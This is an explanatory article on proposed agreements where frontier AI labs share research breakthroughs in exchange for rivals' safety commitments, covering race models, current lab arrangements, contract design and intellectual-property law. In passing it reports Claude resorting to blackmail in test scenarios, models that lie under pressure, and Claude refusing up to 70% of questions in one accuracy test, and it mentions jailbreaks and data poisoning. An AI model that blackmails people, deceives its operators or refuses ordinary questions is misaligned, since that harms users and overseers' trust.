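# Agreements between AI labs to share research breakthroughs on condition of safety commitments

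## What is a conditional research-sharing agreement between AI labs?

A conditional research-sharing agreement is a deal in which one AI developer shares a discovery with its competitors only if they meet, and keep meeting, stated safety commitments. The developers are frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

In a hypothetical case, Lab A develops a training method that cuts the cost of a large training run from $1 billion to $600 million. Its rivals, Labs B and C, would probably need a year to find the method. Lab A offers it to both now if they agree to have outside auditors test every major model before release, and to hold back any model that the auditors find could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Lab A will submit to the same audits. Lab B, which is well behind and short of money, accepts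 within a week. Lab C hesitates because it thinks it can find the method in less than a year and doesn't want outsiders examining its unreleased models.

Nobody has reported an agreement like this between AI labs, so most of the evidence on whether it would work is indirect. Some comes from mathematical models of how self-interested rivals would behave. Some comes from other fields, such as nuclear power and medicine, where people have shared knowledge conditionally for decades. The rest comes from partial arrangements between AI labs, such as the safety collaboration among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that Kitson (2026) described in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

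*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) contains the formal model closest to Lab A's offer. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects how states use it. In the model, the side that is behind, called the laggard, promises to stay out of one line of technology, and in return the leader shares discoveries of other kinds. The pact is self-enforcing because either side would be worse off if it broke the pact, so no court is needed. The model only loosely fits AI labs. Stafford and Trager had competition between great powers in mind, and their laggard gives up a technology altogether, whereas Labs B and C would only have to let auditors in.

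### The parts of an agreement

Any such agreement has to specify what the leader shares, who receives it, what the recipients must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

The shared result has to be a breakthrough, meaning one large enough that rivals would change their own work to obtain it. No lab will agree to audits in exchange for a minor trick. The form in which the result is shared also matters. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report that raised the idea of sharing some capability information only with trusted parties, asked whether such sharing should cover code, research papers or informal notes. Lab B may learn from a paper that a method works but still need months to get the details right, while working code would save it most of that time.

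The recipient may be a single rival or a pool, a group of labs that share research with one another under common membership conditions. A pool spreads the benefits and duties across more labs. It also looks more like competitors acting together, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together will bring antitrust scrutiny.

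The safety commitment is a stated duty that recipients must meet, such as outside audits, security standards or limits on deployment. Lab A's demand for audits is plausible. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Almost any version of the deal should include security standards, because a recipient with poor security could leak the breakthrough to labs that made no safety commitment.

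The agreement also needs verification, which means that someone other than the lab that made a promise checks whether the lab is keeping it. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and talks with the engineers responsible. An auditor would need roughly that much access to tell Lab A whether Lab B was keeping its word. But OpenAI signed the agreements with its evaluators itself. Under a sharing agreement, Lab A would want a say in who audits Lab B, and Lab B would want to be sure that the auditor would not pass on its secrets.

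Breaches are hard to penalize once the research has been shared. If Lab B stops admitting auditors a year after it learned the training method, Lab A cannot take that knowledge back. It can only withhold something Lab B has not yet received, such as the next discovery, or collect money that Lab B would owe for the breach. Lab A has much more to withhold if the agreement covers a series of discoveries rather than one.

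### Why a lab may fear acting alone

Labs B and C could adopt outside audits now, without any inducement. The usual explanation for why they might not is a race, in which each developer goes faster or takes less care for fear that a rival will finish first.

As a made-up example, suppose Labs B and C are each deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. The lab that comes first gains 100, and the other gains nothing. If both test, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect to gain 50. If only one skips the tests, its chance of coming first rises to 80%. Each lab that skips also adds a 10% chance of an accident in which both labs lose 200, an expected loss of 20 for each.

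A lab that skips while its rival tests can then expect 80 minus 20, or 60, and the rival can expect 20 minus 20, or 0. If both skip, each can expect 50 minus 40, or 10. Whatever its rival does, a lab does better by skipping. It can expect 60 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 10 instead of 0 if the rival skips. So both skip, even if neither is reckless or misinformed, and each can expect 10, when each could have expected 50 if both had tested.

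The result depends heavily on how much a small lead raises a lab's chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance as they race to deploy a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. The same is true in the example above. If skipping the tests raised a lab's chance of winning only to 55%, it could expect 35 against a careful rival, less than the 50 it would get by testing. Testing would also be the better choice against a careless rival.

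People in experiments behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. We can infer little about real labs from the size of this effect, because company boards answer to investors and regulators and the participants did not. But its direction matters for conditional sharing, because a leading lab would make its offer to a lab that has fallen behind.

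*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that building highly capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. It also argues that racing leads to secrecy and makes it harder for the parties (presumably the United States and China) to cooperate on safety research. If so, a race reduces the cooperation that might have slowed it down.

Labs sometimes act alone. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors don't always see caution as a loss, though one day's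 trading is weak evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but said that common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies.

Conditional sharing is meant to change the payoffs. In the first version of the example, skipping the tests is worth 10 more than doing them, whatever the rival does. If Lab A offered any lab that did the tests access to a method that saved 15 in costs, testing would become the better choice for both. This assumes that the method doesn't make an accident more likely or more severe, which is doubtful for some kinds of knowledge.

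### Safety research, capability advances and warnings

A lab could share safety research, capability advances or warnings about threats, and the argument for attaching conditions is different in each case.

Safety research is work on making models less likely to cause harm, or on measuring whether they could. Suppose Lab A discovers a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators. The discovery does the most good when every lab has it, because a deceptive model would cause damage beyond the lab that built it. Stafford and Trager similarly start from the observation that the benefits of deploying new technologies are often private, while the risks are widely spread. If Lab A withholds its detection method from Lab C as a punishment for refusing audits, Lab C's models become more dangerous than they had to be, and Lab A is exposed to that danger too.

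Withholding safety research is also a weak threat. The lab most willing to accept conditions in exchange for it is likely to be one that already cares about safety, and the lab that Lab A most wants to influence may not mind going without it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on the opposite approach of publishing safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them. But a detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which generally argues for openness, accepts that labs cannot or should not share some information for reasons of safety, security, ethics or law. In such cases it makes more sense to ask the recipient for good security than for unrelated concessions.

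A capability advance is a discovery that makes AI models more capable or cheaper to train. Lab A's training method is one, and it is a strong inducement because every lab wants it, including a lab with no interest in safety. But Lab B saves $400 million on each large run and may well spend the money on a bigger model. It also narrows Lab A's lead, and Lab A may respond by speeding up its own work. Sharing the method in exchange for audits could therefore shorten the time that everyone has to prepare for more dangerous models.

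The main difficulty with these agreements is that the more leverage a piece of knowledge gives, the riskier it is to share. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids this problem by separating the technology the laggard gives up from the technologies it gets help with. That separation may be hard to achieve in AI, where a better training method tends to improve many of a model's abilities at once, including dangerous ones.

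A similar trade-off is already debated about Anthropic. Amodei concedes that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which is a poor trade if the safety standards it spreads are inadequate. This objection would be stronger against a lab that gave its training methods away. Amodei's defence would also be stronger, because the recipients would be bound to the better practices, whereas now they only feel some pressure to copy them. Which consideration matters more depends on how much the commitments reduce the risk and how much time is lost by sharing.

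Warnings are the simplest of the three. A lab notices that users have found a way around its safeguards, or that a new model can do something alarming, and tells the others. The voluntary commitments that American labs made to the White House in 2023 cover "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a voluntary agreement whose signatories exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities.

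Making warnings conditional on audits would usually be counterproductive. An attacker blocked by Lab A can try Lab C an hour later, so a warning delayed by a month of bargaining would do little good. The sensible condition is confidentiality, so that attackers can't use the warning as a manual. Warnings about capabilities are somewhat riskier, because rivals also learn from them that a capability is possible. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) concerns this harder case, in which a lab sees early signs of a dangerous capability before releasing the model.

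### Publication, licences and if-then commitments

Open publication gives the discovery to everyone, including labs that have refused every safety commitment. That makes it suitable for most safety research. But if Lab A publishes a capability advance, such as a new training method, it loses its leverage, because Lab C can use the method and still refuse audits.

An ordinary commercial licence sets conditions that serve the owner, such as paying a fee, keeping the method confidential and not reselling it. Under conditional sharing, at least part of what the recipient gives in return is a commitment about its conduct, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the deal. The two can overlap, since Lab A could charge a fee and demand audits in the same contract, and a licence may be the most convenient legal form for the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding contract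 to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. They would exchange access for safety purposes but would not share discoveries.

Conditional sharing is most easily confused with the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A lab promises that if one of its models has capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, a model can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The lab could deploy that model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly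 unlikely to steal it. Because tests are imperfect, the lab can act when a model seems close to having the capability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines by 2024.

An if-then commitment is conditional on what the lab's own model can do, while conditional sharing depends on how another lab behaves. A lab can make an if-then commitment by itself, without anyone receiving research in return. A sharing agreement can also use an if-then commitment as its condition. For example, Lab A offers its rivals a training method if they commit to holding back a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon.

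Karnofsky doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggests that early commitments can include an escape clause, which lets a lab stop complying if a developer that has made no such promise comes close to building more capable models. The clause protects careful labs from losing to careless ones, but it also lets one holdout release all the others from their promises. Lab A's offer would give Lab C a reason to sign, which an if-then commitment cannot do by itself. If Lab C refused and caught up anyway, Labs A and B would want an escape clause of their own.

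## What do AI labs share with each other now, and on what terms?

As of early December 2026, no AI lab is publicly known to have given a rival a capability advance in return for safety commitments, though private contracts may exist. Labs do warn one another about dangers, publish some of their safety research, and let rivals test their models. They usually ask for little in return and seldom state a penalty for breaking the terms.

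### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum looks most like a pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member firm has signed, and only members receive what the others share.

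Under the agreement, vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from. Threats include the people who might try to break into a model and the methods they might use. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

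The Forum also calls this last category "capability advances", meaning new things a model can do rather than new training methods. If Lab A found that its latest model could plan a serious cyberattack, it could tell Lab B under the agreement. Lab B would then know what to look for in its own models, but not how Lab A had trained the model.

The main condition is membership in the Forum. At the launch, the founders said that a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The commitment requirement is only loosely a safety condition, because the founders didn't say how much safety work would be enough or who would check that a member kept it up. A lab could plausibly meet it without giving an auditor access to its unreleased models.

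Once they join, members share information voluntarily. The Forum's announcement lists no duties for a firm that receives a warning, and no penalties for a firm that leaks one or does not report a danger. The full agreement isn't public, but it very probably contains confidentiality terms, because the Forum spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. That is a long time for a deal limited to risks to national security and public safety. A deal over training methods would presumably take longer, because they are worth far more commercially.

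It is hard to tell how much the members exchange. The Forum gives two examples from its earlier work, when it helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's threat reports. Both companies published that material, so the examples are weak evidence that members would share information they preferred to keep secret.

### Access to models

Labs have also let rivals use their models for safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the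 questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

The only real condition was that each company tested the other's models. Neither publicly promised to fix what its rival found or to hold back a model that did badly, so there were few commitments to breach. Neither gave up much, since the models were already on sale. The tests were still useful, because a competitor's researchers have no reason to judge a rival's model leniently. Mint reported negotiations over a binding contract, which suggests that both companies want to do more of this testing.

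At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, Wired reported in August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Anthropic could punish the alleged breach quickly because it still controlled OpenAI's access, whereas a lab that shares its research loses control of it.

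Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is a larger arrangement of the same kind. It gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding software flaws to release generally. The partners are meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The partners include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own AI models.

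Anthropic gave rivals such as Google access to Mythos because they run or maintain software that many people depend on. Google did not have to accept audits of its Gemini models in return. Anthropic announced no specific penalty for a partner that misused Mythos, although it could presumably end that partner's access.

Project Glasswing lets its partners use a capable model but doesn't share the research behind it. A developer with access could still gain some of the model's capability by training its own model on the answers. But access reveals much less than sharing a training method would, and the owner can withdraw it. If a lab wanted to reward rivals for accepting audits, early access to a strong model might be safer to offer than the method used to build it.

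### Published and unpublished safety research

Labs publish a good deal of their safety research without conditions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an unusual way of encouraging other companies to copy its practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, but the claim is plausible for practices that job candidates can see from outside. It is much less plausible for the details of how a lab trains its models.

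Labs also leave some safety work unpublished, though outsiders can't say how much. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

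The DeepMind embargo applies to research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety work. The concern about Gemini's image is more relevant, because a paper that exposes a model's dangerous behaviour is likely to make the model look bad. Anthropic researchers have informally described a freer policy, under which teams can usually publish but weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

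The effort of writing up results probably explains much of the unpublished work at every lab. Many results are small, and the people who could write them up are busy. Publishing some findings would also help attackers, and publishing can bring bad press. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, many news articles vilified Claude, although Anthropic's later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A lab that had run the same tests without publishing the results would have avoided this coverage.

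Competition also gives labs a reason to keep safety research secret, since some safety techniques improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make models safer, and it helped turn them into successful chatbots. A lab that found a much better version would have the usual commercial reasons to keep it secret. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

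A pool could get labs to share some of this research more easily than the rest. A lab that withholds results because it fears bad publicity or misuse could send them privately to other members, on condition that the recipients keep them confidential and secure. A lab that withholds results to stay ahead of the other members would need something valuable in return.

### The proposed standards body

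OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been discussing common safety standards. Their working-group meetings began in July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the discussions were under way before Amodei called for coordination in September.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, which Business Today reports Anthropic had proposed.

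The three companies at first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, said they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Nobody had reliably reported a launch by early December.

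The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as its founders tentatively call it, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would also specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

The working group had not decided on the membership rules or whether the body should test models itself. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although a developer could be included later if one of its models passed a capability threshold.

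The reported plan would make a sharing agreement easier to write, though it would not require the companies to share research. Two labs would otherwise have to negotiate what counts as an adequate audit and which auditors both could trust. A common standard with a list of certified auditors would settle much of that.

It is unclear how the new body would enforce its standards. It is patterned on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms, but Stan notes that the labs' version has no announced enforcement powers. FINRA's strength comes largely from the law, which requires most firms that sell securities to the American public to belong to it, so a firm it expels loses much of its business. A lab expelled from a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models.

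Expulsion would matter more if membership gave labs something they badly wanted, such as access to one another's breakthroughs. But this would also strengthen an objection 李 reports, that the body could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for another reason, warning that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organization.

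Labs have also made further promises that involve no exchange of research. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced. As with the White House accord, a company that breaks its commitments would not lose access to any rival's discoveries.

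### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a promise in 2018 that comes closer to conditional sharing, although it has never acted on it. Its Charter, a short statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

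Under this clause, the follower helps the leader, the reverse of Lab A's offer. OpenAI promised its help as a follower, and the leader would qualify by already being careful. This could ease a race more directly than sharing a training method, since the leader would have one fewer competitor to fear. It would also concentrate more talent, and perhaps more computing power, in the leading project, which is reassuring only if that project is as careful as it seems.

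The clause is too loose for a rival to rely on. OpenAI did not say what assistance would include, and it stated no consequence for failing to help. It also did not appoint anyone else to judge whether a project was value-aligned or close to success, so it could always conclude that a competitor fell short. With large investments at stake, it would have strong reasons to do so.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it today. OpenAI continues to compete with Anthropic and Google, which both say they take safety seriously. Claims Journal reports that in September 2026 Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for working with them on safety.

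## How could such an agreement be written?

OpenAI's Charter did not specify what help rivals would get or who would decide whether they qualified. A lab that wanted its competitors to change their conduct in return for research would have to settle both points in a contract. The first step would be to decide who the parties are.

### A licence, an exchange or a pool

The simplest form is a standing licence. Lab A publishes its terms, and any developer that accepts them gets the method. Nobody has to bargain, and rivals have less reason to accuse Lab A of favouring one of them. But terms that suit everybody are hard to draft, because an audit that Google could easily afford might ruin a small developer. Lab A also gets no research in return, and it must separately promise to undergo the same audits.

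In a two-sided exchange, Labs A and B negotiate terms that suit them both. Lab A might share its training method in exchange for audits and some of Lab B's results. Each lab then has something to withhold if the other stops complying. The drawback is that every pair of labs needs its own contract, so three labs need three contracts and six need fifteen. Each contract also has to settle what a lab may tell other labs about what it learned from its partner.

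A pool replaces all of these with one set of rules. It needs a rule on contributions, since otherwise each member would do best by taking everything and giving little. It also needs a rule on improvements. If Lab B makes Lab A's method twice as good, requiring Lab B to share the improvement spreads the gain but gives Lab B less reason to look for it. A licence is probably enough for a single breakthrough, but a pool seems better for a series of discoveries, despite the added antitrust risk.

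### What the labs would share

Stafford and Trager suggest two ways to define what the leader must share. It could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

If the contract specifies what to share by date, the labs don't have to describe secret discoveries in it. With a one-year lag, Lab A would hand over in January 2028 everything it knew in January 2027. But "everything" at a large lab includes failed experiments, customers' data and ways around its own safeguards, so the contract would need to limit sharing to a defined field, such as training efficiency, and list exclusions. Lab A could also withhold its best result, though Stafford and Trager think a leader can probably hide a discovery only as long as it forgoes the profit from using it in commercial products.

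Milestones are more precise, but the labs have to name them before anyone reaches them. They can describe the result rather than the method, for example "any technique that trains a model of a given standard with half the computing power". A contract for one existing result is the easiest to write, but it leaves Lab A with the least leverage afterwards.

### Which safety conditions are precise enough

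The labs have already drafted most of the conditions they would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. But each company wrote its policy for itself, and many of the terms depend on the company's own judgement.

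Capability thresholds are a good example. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about what is meaningful. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, changed how it applied this threshold in April and revised it again in July, noting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A lab also usually decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In a contract between rivals, somebody else would have to make that decision.

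A numerical test result leaves less room for argument. xAI's policy allows it to deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A contract could adopt this rule almost unchanged if the auditor wrote the questions and kept them secret. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to refuse those and little else. But a precise limit can still be lax. xAI also accepts a dishonesty rate just under 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

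The timing of tests is also easy to specify. Microsoft checks its frontier models for signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter one pushed its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. So the contract should also specify what the tester gets, such as a version of the model without its safeguards and enough time to draw out its full abilities.

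Security is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to security levels based on a framework from the research organization RAND. The company recommends level 2 for a model that could help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI development. A contract could name a level and have outside specialists try to break in. The contract would have to leave out a clause in Google DeepMind's policy that lets the company accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because rivals do no better. For models that could fully automate its research teams, Google DeepMind recommends level 4 but says the whole field must adopt it. This condition suits a pool because each member would know that the others bore the same burden.

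Promises to halt are the hardest to turn into contract terms. Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", but doesn't define what is sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployment and can accept whatever risk remains. A contract would work better if it tied the halt to an event that outsiders can observe. For example, it could bar a lab from releasing a model until the auditor has delivered its report, or while the model is failing a named test.

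These promises can also change. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Under the current policy, its firmest commitments to delay depend on its competitors. One applies when Anthropic clearly has a significant lead, and another when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a comparably capable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. A pool could supply some of that evidence, because its members would see one another's audit results. But a single capable lab outside the pool could prevent the second commitment from applying.

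The most usable terms in Anthropic's policy concern outside reviewers. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have no financial interest or close personal relationships there. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. An auditor funded only by a pool's fees would fail that test. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. An arbitrator could check most of these terms without knowing much about AI.

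Anthropic would probably object to a long list of fixed requirements. It has found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. That approach is reasonable for a company governing itself in a fast-moving field, but a rival needs to know what it will get for its research. A sensible compromise is to fix the dates, access, security tests and independence rules in the contract, and let an outside body update the safety tests.

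The contract should also state its terms in full rather than refer to a member's current policy. Otherwise a member could change its duties by revising that policy. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### How to sell an idea without giving it away

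Lab B would want to know that Lab A's method works before agreeing to years of audits. But if Lab A explains the method, Lab B can use it and decline the deal. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem, which can arise in any sale of information.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who showed officials his marine chronometer and then struggled for decades to collect the reward. In the paper's model, suppose an invention is worth 100 with a buyer's backing and 60 if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor reveals it, the buyer can take it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and settles for 60, and the other 40 is lost.

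The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement that Lab B signs before it sees the research. Stephenson and colleagues argue that such agreements often fail because the owner has to detect misuse and then prove it in court. They are also risky for an honest buyer. If Lab B was already working on a similar method, Lab A might later accuse it of theft.

A neutral expert bound to secrecy could instead train two small models, one with the method and one without, and tell Lab B only how much computing power the method saved. However, savings in small models sometimes disappear in large ones, and a full-scale test might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people outside the labs could do the work, and the expert would still know the secret afterward.

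Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing the expert with software agents that negotiate inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In the example above, the two sides would split the gain of 40 equally, leaving the inventor with 80 and the buyer with 20.

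The proposal is theoretical, and the method could be too valuable for the hardware to protect. In the model, a secret is safe only if the hardware providers who might conspire to steal it would gain less from it than they could expect to lose in penalties. A breakthrough in AI training might well be worth more than that. Secure hardware could also show that the method was worth having, but it could not make Lab B keep its promises afterwards. A buyer can pay money at the moment of release, whereas Lab B would have to honor its commitments over several years.

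Escrow helps a little in holding both labs to their promises. Lab A gives its code to a third party, and Lab B gives the same party a deposit. The third party releases the code once an auditor confirms that Lab B has met the first conditions, and returns the deposit in stages as Lab B meets the later ones. Lab A then can't withhold the code after Lab B has met the first conditions, and Lab B loses the rest of its deposit if it stops complying.

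The labs could agree to share research in steps, which limits what either side can lose at once. Lab A might first share the measured savings, then a written description, and finally the working code. This works only if the last step is worth waiting for. If Lab B's engineers could rebuild the code from the description in a month, they would have little reason to pass the audit required to receive it.

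Sharing by date avoids some of the problem because Lab B doesn't have to value each discovery. It agrees to receive whatever Lab A knew a year earlier, without seeing it first, and can roughly judge its value from the models Lab A has already released.

### Which laws would protect the research

Most training methods are trade secrets. The law protects them as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so Lab A can share its method under confidentiality terms without losing protection. It can let auditors see the method on the same terms. Anthropic lets outside reviewers see almost all of its risk reports but forbids them to reveal details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Trade secret law doesn't stop Lab C from discovering the method independently, though, and the protection ends once the method becomes generally known. Every lab that joins the pool adds hundreds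 of people who could leak the method or take it to their next job.

A patent would let Lab A sue even a lab that found the method independently. But Lab A would have to publish how the method worked, and developers could use it freely in countries where Lab A had no patent. Lab A would also struggle to prove that a rival was using the method inside its own data centres.

Copyright covers Lab A's code but not the ideas in it, so Lab B's engineers could study the code and write their own version. Copyright still matters here because programmers have used it for decades to attach conditions to the work they share.

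The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone may use and change GPL software, but whoever distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence and make the source code available. The duties therefore bind people who have never dealt with the code's author. Responsible AI Licenses apply a similar idea to AI models. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions.

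Neither licence would work unchanged for Lab A. The BLOOM licence restricts what people do with a model but doesn't require them to admit auditors. The GPL's main duties begin when somebody distributes the software, but Lab B would run Lab A's training code privately and sell access to the resulting model. Lab A's conditions would therefore have to apply whenever a lab used the code to train a model, or deployed a model trained with it.

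The wording of those conditions can determine what Lab A could do about a breach. The leading American case is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, which allegedly included files from the project without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the project's licence required. The trial court thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract.

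The appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed people to copy and change the software "provided that" they met its terms, and the court held that these words made the terms conditions of the permission itself. A user who ignores such a condition has no permission to copy the work and may be infringing copyright, whereas one who breaks a separate promise, which lawyers call a covenant, still has permission and has only breached a contract.

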